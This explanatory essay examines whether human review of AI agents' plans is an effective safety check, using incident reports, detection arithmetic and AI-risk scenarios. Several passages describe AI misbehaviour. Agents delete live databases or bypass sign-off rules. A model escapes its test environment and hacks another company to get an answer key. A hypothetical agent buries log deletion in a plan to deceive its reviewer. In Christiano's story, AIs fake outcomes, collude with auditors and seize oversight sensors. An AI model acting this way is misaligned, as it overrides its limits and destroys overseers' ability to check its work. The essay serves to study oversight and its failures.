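# Whether human evaluation can serve as an effective check on plans proposed by AI

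## What it means for a person to check an AI's plan

In human review of AI plans, an AI system proposes a course of action and a person, the reviewer, decides whether it goes ahead. The system is usually an AI agent, meaning one that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Programmers review plans daily using the "plan mode" of the main coding agents, in which the agent investigates a task and writes down what it intends to do before it changes anything. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies the idea more broadly, requiring people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. Both uses assume that people with the power to stop an AI system will use it when they should.

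Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent reads the old database and the code that depends on it, then writes a plan: copy the tables, convert the dates to the new format, point the website at the new database on Sunday night, and delete the old one once both have the same number of rows. An engineer reads the plan and can accept it, edit it (for example, to keep the old database for thirty days), or refuse it. The plan has a flaw that she may miss. Matching row counts show that every record arrived, but they don't show that the dates were converted correctly, so the agent could delete the only correct copy.

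### Before, during and after the work

In plan review, the engineer judges the whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally blocks edits during planning, and the user then approves the plan, changes it in a text editor or sends the agent back to keep planning. xAI's coding tool has a similar screen, where the user can also comment on single lines. This screen appears even if the user has set the tool to approve everything else automatically. The reviewer reads what the agent intends to do, in prose, when it is easiest to change. But the agent may have to change the plan after starting work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can revise an approved plan when a test fails or software packages conflict. Unless the revision also goes to the reviewer, she has approved only a plan that the agent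 no longer follows.

Action approval means allowing or refusing single steps before the agent takes them. Here the engineer would see the exact command that deletes the old database, which is more precise than the plan's prose, but she wouldn't see the reasoning behind it or whether the dates had converted properly. Since an agent may take hundreds of steps, designers usually filter which ones need approval. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents that use a web browser, developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always needs the person's approval because it is labelled irreversible, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so the reviewer relies on a language model to decide which clicks need approval.

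In outcome review, the person judges the agent's work after it is done. The engineer can open the new database and look at real dates, which is better evidence than any plan, but by then the old database may be gone. Often she will look at the agent's account of its work instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to fill a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two.

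In practice, these kinds of review overlap. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its output, several assumed the agent had followed the plan they had agreed to, so they read less of the code. Product defaults also encourage less human review. Claude Code sessions in a terminal now start in an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The first option on the plan screen is to approve the plan and continue in that mode. A person's reading of the plan may therefore be the last human judgement before the work is finished.

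### Five conditions for an effective check

Reviewers can fail for reasons that have little to do with diligence. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power over it, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the knowledge part more finely: the information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Both works are conceptual, and neither tests its list in a trial. For plans, they come down to five conditions:

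1. The proposal shows what matters.
2. The reviewer can tell a good plan from a bad one.
3. The reviewer has time to look.
4. The reviewer is free to refuse.
5. A refusal changes what happens.

A plan can read well and still leave out the fact that decides whether it will work. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use agents' plans. One had received a plan that a network restriction made impossible, and the only record of the restriction was deep in another team's wiki. Reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed it. Complete information also doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the background to use it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unfamiliar code library they usually have to trust the model. Another read every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier,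 found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

Reviewers partly choose how much time they spend checking a plan. Six of the ten practitioners in the *Waypoint* interviews skimmed plans, capped the time they spent on them or passed them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The group was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but their reasons make sense. Often they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. One spent under five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. That is a reasonable way to divide one's attention unless the plan ends by deleting something, as the database migration did.

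A reject button alone doesn't make a person free to refuse an AI's plan. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer also needs authority and willingness, and they warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. For example, if a manager judges an engineer by how many migrations she finishes, each plan she refuses hurts her record.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents, several of which involved pseudo-options. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that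 two people must sign off on changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon attributes that outage to user error, but the sign-off rule still did not bind the agent.

Agents also depart from accepted plans in smaller ways. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan one software feature with an agent's ordinary plan mode and another with Waypoint, the researchers' own tool for commenting on plans. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans. Of the developers' requests that had made it into the plans and that the researchers could trace, agents followed 31 of 33 under Waypoint and 11 of 18 under the ordinary mode. The counts are small and the two sets of requests differ in kind, so the comparison between the tools is only suggestive. Still, six of the seven requests that agents dropped in the ordinary mode were for extra checks, namely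 tests, final verification or delivery in small steps.

### Detection, false alarms and base rates

A reviewer who meets all five conditions will still make errors, either approving a bad plan or rejecting a good one. The detection rate is the share of bad plans that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good plans rejected. The reviewer's usefulness also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all proposed plans that are bad.

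Suppose that agents submit 1,000 plans and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 2%. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.) The reviewer catches 60% of the harmful plans and rejects 10% of the 980 good ones. She therefore stops 12 harmful plans and lets 8 pass, and she refuses 98 good plans. Of her 110 refusals, 12 are justified, or about 11%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*,

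$$\text{share of refusals that are justified} = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

Only 11% of the refusals stop a harmful plan, but the review still does some good. Of the 890 plans that go ahead, 0.9% are harmful, down from 2% before review. The reviewer needlessly refuses about eight plans for every harmful one stopped. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, this is worthwhile if a harmful plan does more than eight times the damage of a needless refusal. That is surely true when the harm is a lost customer database, but not when it is a misplaced button.

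The low share of justified refusals is due more to the low base rate of harmful plans than to the reviewer's skill. If 200 of 1,000 plans were harmful, the same skill would lead her to refuse 120 harmful plans and 80 good ones, so 60% of her refusals would be justified. When only 2% of plans are harmful, most of her refusals are mistaken. This might encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

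Could she simply be stricter? Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates skill from strictness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work and gives the standard measure of skill,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(D) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who refuses plans at random scores zero. The reviewer in the example scores about 1.5. If she keeps that skill but becomes suspicious enough to catch 90% of harmful plans, her false alarm rate rises to 40%: she now stops 18 harmful plans and refuses 392 good ones. Anyone who reports a detection rate without a false alarm rate may be measuring suspicion.

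Companies often have neither figure, only an approval rate, which carries almost no information about the quality of review. All four reviewers below approve 890 of the same 1,000 plans.

| Reviewer | Harmful plans refused (of 20) | Good plans refused (of 980) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 12 | 98 | 89% |
| One who refuses 11% of plans at random | about 2 | about 108 | 89% |
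| One who catches every harmful plan | 20 | 90 | 89% |
| One who misses every harmful plan | 0 | 110 | 89% |

Felder and colleagues cite an approval rate from HULA, a coding system that requires engineers to approve a plan before it writes code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. That could reflect good plans, careless engineers or a mixture, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone. Approval rates also leave out the edits people make before approving a plan. In the *Waypoint* experiment, every session ended in an accepted plan because the developers worked on each plan until they were satisfied with it. In some sessions they corrected required behaviour or added tests, but in seven of the 32 they made no substantive comment.

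To measure what share of bad plans reviewers catch, researchers have to know which plans were bad. They can plant flaws in advance or follow plans, including the approved ones, through to their results.

### Mistaken plans and deceptive plans

Bad plans reach the reviewer in two ways, and evidence about one does not fully apply to the other. Some contain honest mistakes. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes how he lost the live database of his teaching site this way. Grigorev teaches Terraform, a tool that keeps a file listing the cloud resources it manages and can destroy everything on the list with one command. He had left that file on an old laptop, and without it his agent began to build duplicates of everything. During the clean-up he copied across an archive containing the real file, and the agent unpacked it into the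 working folder. The agent then suggested a single destroy command instead of deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run. Because the list now described the live site, the command deleted the database and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service restored the database a day later from a hidden copy.

He knew the tool well, and the suggestion was a good one given what he believed, but he did not know that the list had changed. He had also switched off the agent's permission prompts. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", as Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Nothing in either account suggests that the agent was concealing anything.

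A deceptive plan is one whose content or wording helps it get past the reviewer. In the migration example, an agent might bury the deletion of security logs in a long list of routine clean-up steps because it has a goal the engineer would reject. Selection for approval, which means choosing or training a planner by how well reviewers rate its plans, can produce a similar result without any such goal, because it also rewards plans that only look good.

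A detection rate measured on honest mistakes will probably overstate how well a reviewer catches deceptive plans, because a deceptive plan puts the harm where she isn't looking, while an honest mistake can fall anywhere. Incident records help mainly with mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that many of their cases involved no adversary, only an agent that had misread an ordinary request, and they caution that their counts do not show how common any failure is. A successful deception enters such a record only if somebody later discovers it, so evidence on deceptive plans has to come largely from experiments in which researchers arrange the deception themselves and know where it is.

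Deception would also be hard to notice in routine statistics. If it cut the detection rate in the worked example from 60% to 20%, the reviewer would stop 4 harmful plans and pass 16 instead of 8, but her approval rate would rise only from 89.0% to 89.8%.

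## Forecasts of people assessing AI plans, and how fast they assume adoption

An organisation's approval rate may barely change when its review stops working, so it could also stop reviewing without noticing the loss. Several forecasters have imagined this happening across a whole economy, and others have designed arrangements to prevent it. Their scenarios differ in who proposes the plans, who assesses them, and what ends the assessment or keeps it going. Most assume that organisations will hand work to AI soon after AI can do it.

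Writing a scenario is a good way to find gaps in an argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, calls this "scenario scrutiny". He said in 2026 on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone spells out the steps involved. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) similarly describes five futures that policymakers can use to test their assumptions. But a scenario can be consistent and still improbable, and adding detail makes it less likely while making it more convincing. If a scenario requires four independent events, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all four happen is 24%.

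### How review could end

In Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), people stop checking because the results look good. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines companies giving AI more and more ambitious work while few people worry about the risks. Some systems misbehave. One told to make money, for example, finds security holes and steals from other people's bank accounts. Developers respond by training the systems on human feedback, but this often only delays the discovery of the next problem. Companies keep deploying stronger systems.

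In the comments under the post, Karnofsky agreed that it would help to separate planning from execution and have someone independent check how a plan is going. He feared that this would always take more effort than giving an AI a goal and a terminal and letting it work. As long as AI systems are unreliable, companies make the effort because they get poor results without it. That reason weakens as the systems improve. Users find that the work goes better and faster the less they interfere, and they never see a downside, although there may be one.

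One reader thought this unlikely. The reader argued that people skip the plan when a system has a good record on very similar tasks and uses standard methods, because they can guess roughly what it will do. A passenger in a reliable self-driving car might fall asleep without looking at the route, but can still count on the car to stay on the road. Few people would let a largely untested system pursue a goal by a plan they knew nothing about, especially if they were legally liable for the damage. The reader also found it improbable that all the conditions Karnofsky's story depends on would hold together: widely known failures, no better training method, continued deployment, and no effective pushback from the public or shareholders. But strong competition would make several of these conditions more likely at once, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk.

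The two also disagreed about which failures people would notice. The reader pointed out that a company notices when its website crashes and a bank notices a theft. Karnofsky replied that programmers cut corners in ways that surface much later, if ever, and that officials have plotted coups while appearing loyal. The reader thought a coup was very different from a bug, because an AI could hide a coup only if it understood its own situation and could foresee what its overseers would look for. Karnofsky expects AI systems to gain that understanding as people give them harder tasks.

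A recent incident partly supports each of them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, describes how an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. This is similar to the bank theft in Karnofsky's story, and nobody had approved the steps the model took. But the hack had a victim and was discovered, whereas the badly converted dates in the database migration harm nobody until somebody needs an old date.

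In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), imagined a more careful society that fails anyway. People keep checking but lose the ability to judge. At first, AI systems run factories and warehouses, and everything they do makes sense to people. Later, nobody can say what the robots in a new factory are doing, or why one design is better than another. The case for an investment rests on strange predictions about the economy over the next six months. Developers can no longer train a system to produce factory designs that look good to people, because people don't know what a good design looks like. So developers judge by results, checking whether their account balances grow, the products sell, and cities survive in war games.

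At this point outcome review has replaced plan review, and some AI systems find ways to fake the outcomes. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the messages coming out of it so that everything seems fine. People fix each problem by looking further ahead and from more angles. They penalise a system if a fraud is discovered later, audit the auditors, and install a hundred cameras in case someone tampers with one.

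These fixes work for a time. But machines also build the cameras, and eventually people have to ask another AI to find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. In the end the machines disable or seize the sensors, and the reports remain favourable.

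Christiano attributes the failure to the speed of human judgement. The sensors improve only when someone recognises a good idea for a new one or tells a real warning from a bogus one, and people do this slowly while everything around them accelerates. People have also lost much of their freedom to refuse, because a country that shut down its factories to investigate would become militarily irrelevant if it acted alone.

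In this story, which was not his central forecast, he made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He guessed that the change from a "kind of weird" world to one beyond human control would take 3 to 30 years. He centred the story on 3 years, which felt a bit fast to him, and thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

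*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives its characters even less time. A fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. The researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress, and soon most of them have nothing useful to add. Then evidence emerges that the newest system is not loyal to the company, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one ending, the committee carries on and humanity dies out. In the other, it slows down and a small group ends up with enormous power. The committee can change what happens by refusing, but the evidence is ambiguous and the members believe they could lose the race if they wait.

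### Designs for keeping people in charge

In an essay written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Eric Drexler proposed keeping AI plans open to inspection by dividing the work among several systems. He contrasts a "unitary agent", which forms its own plans and acts on them, with an "open agency", in which different systems hold different roles. People provide the goal as a prompt, and several generative models propose plans, most of which go unused. Separate critics compare the plans to help with the choice. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a schedule and a budget, and independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan.

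In the database migration, one model might write three plans. A second would look for flaws, such as a check that only compares row counts and so would miss a badly converted date. The engineer would choose a plan, and a third system would carry it out with permission to copy tables but not to delete them. Since the planner has to pass its plan to other systems, there is a written plan that someone can inspect. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

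Adding critics helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three critics misses 40% of harmful plans. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 6.4% of harmful plans. If they learned from the same data and share blind spots, the figure could be as high as 40%, and in that case the second and third critics would add nothing. Drexler asks for diverse critics for this reason, but diversity is hard to verify from outside.

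Drexler and Karnofsky disagree most sharply about what would be gained by merging the roles of planner, manager and auditor. Drexler thinks that large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, already need these roles to be separate, and that merging them would only appear to make the work simpler. Karnofsky expects a merged system to be simpler and faster, and expects companies to drift towards it as a result. Evidence from programming tools so far supports both views. A coding agent's plan mode produces a separate plan for a person to read, but the same agent usually writes the plan and carries it out.

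For some tasks, splitting up the work takes little extra effort. A commenter on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* suggested that if an AI might invent experimental results, an ordinary program could run the AI's algorithm on test cases and insert the real figures into the write-up. The AI then has no chance to make them up, and the reviewer has one less thing to check. This works because the results are easy to measure, and it would help less with a proposal to reorganise a company.

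The most detailed proposal for keeping people in charge is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and governments hold them there while researchers work on alignment.

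In Plan A, people assess AI at several levels, the lowest of which is the single action. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything an AI does and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. People and deliberately misbehaving AIs keep attacking this arrangement to find its weaknesses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such control "does bottom out in human judgement", because a human expert can look at a human-level task and say what the correct behaviour was. He limits the claim to human-level tasks, and this limit is one reason for the pause.

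The human monitors could see only a tiny fraction of the work. Kokotajlo speaks of a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, which is roughly the labour of 100 billion people. If all eight billion people alive did nothing but review, each would have to follow the work of about 12 full-time researchers. So the AI monitors do the first assessment, and their errors limit the second. If they escalate a share *m* of harmful actions, and the human monitor catches a share *D* of the harmful actions she sees, then

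$$\text{overall detection rate} = m \times D.$$

If *m* is 50%, even a perfect human monitor catches only half of the harmful actions. The red-teaming in Plan A is meant to measure and raise *m*, but it can do so only for kinds of misbehaviour somebody has thought to imitate.

Governments make the larger decisions, such as which training methods to allow. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning on the job. American regulators object that nobody can establish that a model is safe before release if it picks up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, then agree to a ban.

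*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical review, quotes this episode at length and objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes. Each country could cripple the other's computing capacity, so each would want to know the rules before signing. The review also sees no reason to expect wise decisions from nations whose influence depends on their bargaining power. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness about research plus case-by-case bargaining is still better than the status quo. That may be right, but the quality of the most important human assessments would then depend on who the presidents are at the time.

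Voters also do some of the assessing. Alexander says the group hopes that AI forecasters will advise the public and politicians, and that trustworthy AIs will be able to make a convincing case for the policies they recommend. People would then judge AI proposals partly by what an AI tells them, which is safe only if they already have good reason to trust it. Around 2040, if researchers are very sure that alignment has worked, human governments still make everyday policy, but AI systems have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and refuse if a leader tries to launch them for no reason.

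Plan A allows for the possibility that the people in it will judge badly. Its appendix on possible failures includes regulators who defer too much to companies, and officials who approve a safety case because they are biased towards their own success. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, expect trouble sooner, with decision makers approving designs that only seem aligned before they have trustworthy AI researchers to help them. Plan A gives something like its own scenario a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

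| Scenario | Who proposes | Who assesses | What ends or preserves assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Commercial AI systems | Users and developers | Ends as good results make checks seem wasteful |
| Christiano | AI designers, investors and generals | People, then sensors and AI auditors | Ends as plans become too complex and machines run the sensors |
| *AI 2027* | A company's AI researchers | Its staff and a committee | Fails in one ending under pressure from a rival |
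| Drexler | Several competing models | People with the help of AI critics | Lasts while roles stay separate |
| AI Futures Project | AIs at the level of top experts | AI monitors, people, governments | Lasts while a treaty holds back competition |

Plan A slows the growth of AI's abilities but still assumes that companies will use those abilities almost at once. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid jobs by 2036–37, a few years after AI matches the best human experts. If hospitals, banks and factories took decades to reorganise, both the abundance and the danger would arrive later.

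### Why an organisation might drop review

The forecasters rarely explain why a sensible manager would give up a check that works. The simplest reason is probably delay. Suppose a project takes 40 hours of work and 2 hours of review (the figures here and in the examples that follow are invented). Skipping the review saves about 5% of the time. If an AI agent does the work in 1 hour and the review still takes 2, the review accounts for most of the project's time, and a team that skips it finishes in 1 hour instead of 3.

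The volume of work also grows. Flybridge's *The Continual Learning Opportunity* (2026), a venture capital firm's article, cites a June 2026 report in which Anthropic said that its typical engineer ships eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Code is not the same thing as plans, but it gives a sense of scale. An engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reviewing would need six hours to read eight times as much with the same care. In general, the share of proposals that get a proper review is at most

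$$c = \frac{H}{N t},$$

where *H* is the reviewers' available time, *N* the number of proposals and *t* the time that one proper review takes. When *N* grows eightfold and nothing else changes, full coverage falls to one-eighth.

The reviewer from the earlier example, who caught 60% of the 20 harmful plans among 1,000, would now face 8,000 plans, of which 160 are harmful. Her company has several options:

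| What the company does | Harmful plans stopped | Harmful plans let through |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase: reviews all 1,000 plans | 12 | 8 |
| Reviews 1,000 of the 8,000 at random | 12 | 148 |
| Reviews all 8,000 in an eighth of the time each, and detection falls to 20% | 32 | 128 |
| Uses a filter that puts half of the harmful plans among the 1,000 she reads | 48 | 112 |
| Hires seven more reviewers like her | 96 | 64 |

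Even the company that hires seven more people lets through eight times as many harmful plans as before. To let through only 8, it would have to catch 95% of the harmful plans or use an agent that proposes fewer. The cheaper options differ less than one might expect. The 20% detection rate for hurried review is a guess, since only experiments can show how far detection falls when people have less time.

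A good track record then makes review look like a poor use of money. Let *L* be the damage from a harmful plan, *K* the cost of refusing a good one and *C* the cost of the reviewer's time. With base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F* as before, the average net benefit of reviewing a plan is

$$bDL - (1-b)FK - C.$$

Suppose *L* is $10,000, *K* is $200 and *C* is $50. When 2% of plans are harmful, the company gains about $50 from each review after costs. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are harmful, the company loses about $64 on each review, and a manager who then stops reviewing is not making a mistake if her figures are right.

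Her figures may well be wrong, because she can count only the failures that somebody discovers. If the company finds out about one harmful plan in twenty, a true rate of 2% will look like 0.1%, and she will drop a review that was worth keeping. She may also credit the agent with the reviewer's work. In the original example, review cut the share of executed plans that were harmful from 2% to 0.9%, so someone who looked only at results would think the agent was more than twice as safe as it was.

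A short record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent that produces a harmful plan 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 300 plans without a harmful one. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the company needs about 3,000 harmless plans. Those plans also have to resemble the agent's future ones, because reformatting 3,000 spreadsheets safely shows little about how an agent would move a hospital's records.

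Reviewers also have good reasons to defer. According to Flybridge, the same Anthropic report compares models with people at choosing what to do next in a real experiment. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. A researcher who overruled such a model whenever she disagreed would make things worse more often than better. She could still improve the results if she could tell which of its choices were bad, but that is a different skill from choosing well herself, and whether it is easier is still disputed.

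Competition strengthens the temptation to skip review. A company that reviews every plan takes 3 hours where its rival takes 1, and customers can't see the benefit of the extra 2 hours until something goes wrong. Even a manager who values review may decide she has to skip it to keep up. But competition doesn't always favour careless companies. Customers may leave a company that loses their data, and insurers, courts and regulators can make a failure more expensive, which raises *L*. Karnofsky's reader made roughly this point about legal liability. Liability works best when the harm is visible, has an identifiable cause and falls on someone able to sue. Karnofsky replied that good regulation often takes much longer to write than AI takes to change.

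### How fast organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the pace of adoption these scenarios assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, however quickly its abilities improve. A company has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and satisfy its regulators before it gains much from a new technology. If they are right, companies would have time to learn which plans people need to check carefully before most of their work depended on AI.

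Someone can hold their position and still worry about AI, since slow adoption doesn't rule out accidents and misuse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that the essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why people share the essay, but the dispute about speed is empirical, and surveys of adoption provide relevant evidence.

Across the American economy, adoption looks gradual. Census Bureau surveys have found that only a minority of businesses use AI. Gallup's surveys of employees show that many more people use it at work occasionally than daily. Companies can also use AI without reorganising around it. In McKinsey's surveys, most respondents say their company uses AI somewhere in the business, but only a minority report any effect on operating profit.

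This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than a three-year transformation of factories, finance and armies. It also counts against any reading of Karnofsky's story in which most companies are already handing over ambitious work. But such surveys measure adoption at a single time. Adoption can start slowly and then accelerate, and we can't tell from the current rate when that would happen. Christiano's longer estimate of 30 years would also fit the pattern well.

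The surveys are a poor test of *AI 2027*, because its story depends on fast adoption only inside one or two AI companies, where adoption has been fast. According to the Anthropic report that Flybridge cites, Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. A laboratory of a few thousand people would barely affect a national average, even if it had handed over nearly all of its research to AI. So the economy could change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect while human review disappears inside the AI companies, where *AI 2027* locates the danger.

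Knowing how many businesses use AI doesn't reveal whether anyone checks what it produces. The share of an organisation's work that AI does without review is

$$u(1-r),$$

where *u* is the share of work that AI proposes and *r* the share of those proposals that a person properly reviews. A publisher that uses AI for 60% of its work and reviews 95% of it leaves 3% unreviewed. A water company that uses AI for 20% of its work and reviews half leaves 10% unreviewed, and its mistakes could do far more harm. A survey of adoption would rank the publisher as the more exposed of the two.

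Slow organisational change could also weaken review. A company can switch on an agent in an afternoon, but it may take years to train reviewers, give them authority to refuse and stop rewarding quick approvals. Software vendors can change how existing customers review AI, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. That change would not have affected the Census Bureau's count of businesses using AI.

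## Arguments on whether judging a plan is easier than making one

However fast organisations adopt AI, human review does little good if the reviewers can't tell which plans are bad. In Christiano's story, people went on checking the factories long after they had stopped understanding them. Many researchers hope to avoid this, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found themselves. Their argument goes roughly like this:

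1. Checking a plan takes less ability than making one.
2. The difference is large enough to make up for a planner's greater ability.
3. A planner that only writes plans can do harm only if somebody approves one.
4. Therefore, people who approve only what they have checked can safely use planners abler than themselves.

Both sides accept that checking something is sometimes easier than producing it. They disagree about whether this is true of plans of action, how much easier checking is, and whether an AI that only writes plans, without carrying them out, is as harmless as it sounds.

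### Puzzles and proofs

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them can try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and will succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes a single multiplication. As the numbers get longer, the search becomes much harder and the multiplication only a little harder. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever found the factors, because a wrong answer fails the multiplication whatever the motive behind it.

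Chess is different. To confirm that a move is safe, a player has to consider the opponent's replies, which is most of the work of choosing the move. Plans of action are more like chess, because a plan is safe only if it avoids serious harm in every situation that might plausibly arise:

$$p \text{ is safe} \iff \text{for every plausible situation } s,\ \text{harm}(p,s) \text{ is acceptable}.$$

A plan that works in one situation may still fail in another, and one failure is enough to show that it is unsafe. So the reviewer has to search too, for situations where the plan fails, and she may be worse at searching than the planner. Once somebody finds such a situation, though, she can often confirm it quickly. The engineer reviewing the database migration might never think about the dates, but she would see the problem at once if a colleague showed her one that had converted wrongly. Proposals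 to give reviewers AI critics rely on problems being easier to confirm than to find.

Mathematicians can check a claim about infinitely many cases because its proof is a finite series of steps. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer usually checks them, using a program such as Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026), by a mathematician who had been working on his own formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, reports that an internal Anthropic model finished one first. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A person can read that statement and let Lean check the proof.

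OpenAI tested this division of labour on a larger scale in October 2026. It had given a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and it published 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 of the problems. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

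About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence for the hopeful argument, because the three shared a single error. Even if including code made no difference, that error had a better than even chance of falling among the papers without it.

The code also needs checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people should run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had done so systematically for the OpenAI release. Lean itself had recently had a bug in the part that guarantees its proofs are sound. A more ordinary problem is that code can correctly prove the wrong thing. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a count from the same article that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI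 had not said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4.

Someone who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main result had been checked would therefore have been wrong about 13% of the time. Reading the formal statement is far easier than reading the proof, but a person still has to compare that statement with what the paper says. Someone who relied on the row counts in the database migration could be misled in the same way.

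Lean also can't decide every question that mathematicians care about. It can check whether a proof is correct, but people have to judge whether its author gave others enough credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct in August 2026. The company answered that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the usual standards.

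### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A task is crisp if people can check the result by criteria they agree on, as with a formal proof or a chess game. Without such criteria the task is fuzzy, and experts may disagree about the same result. Jan Leike discussed this distinction in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024. Leike has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wants AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe.

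Most tasks lie between the extremes. In a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between tasks that aim to make a number go up, normal science, and conceptual research. Normal science is harder to evaluate than a number, but experiments help and people have a good record of judging it. People mostly have to evaluate conceptual research by thinking about whether it is right, and experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

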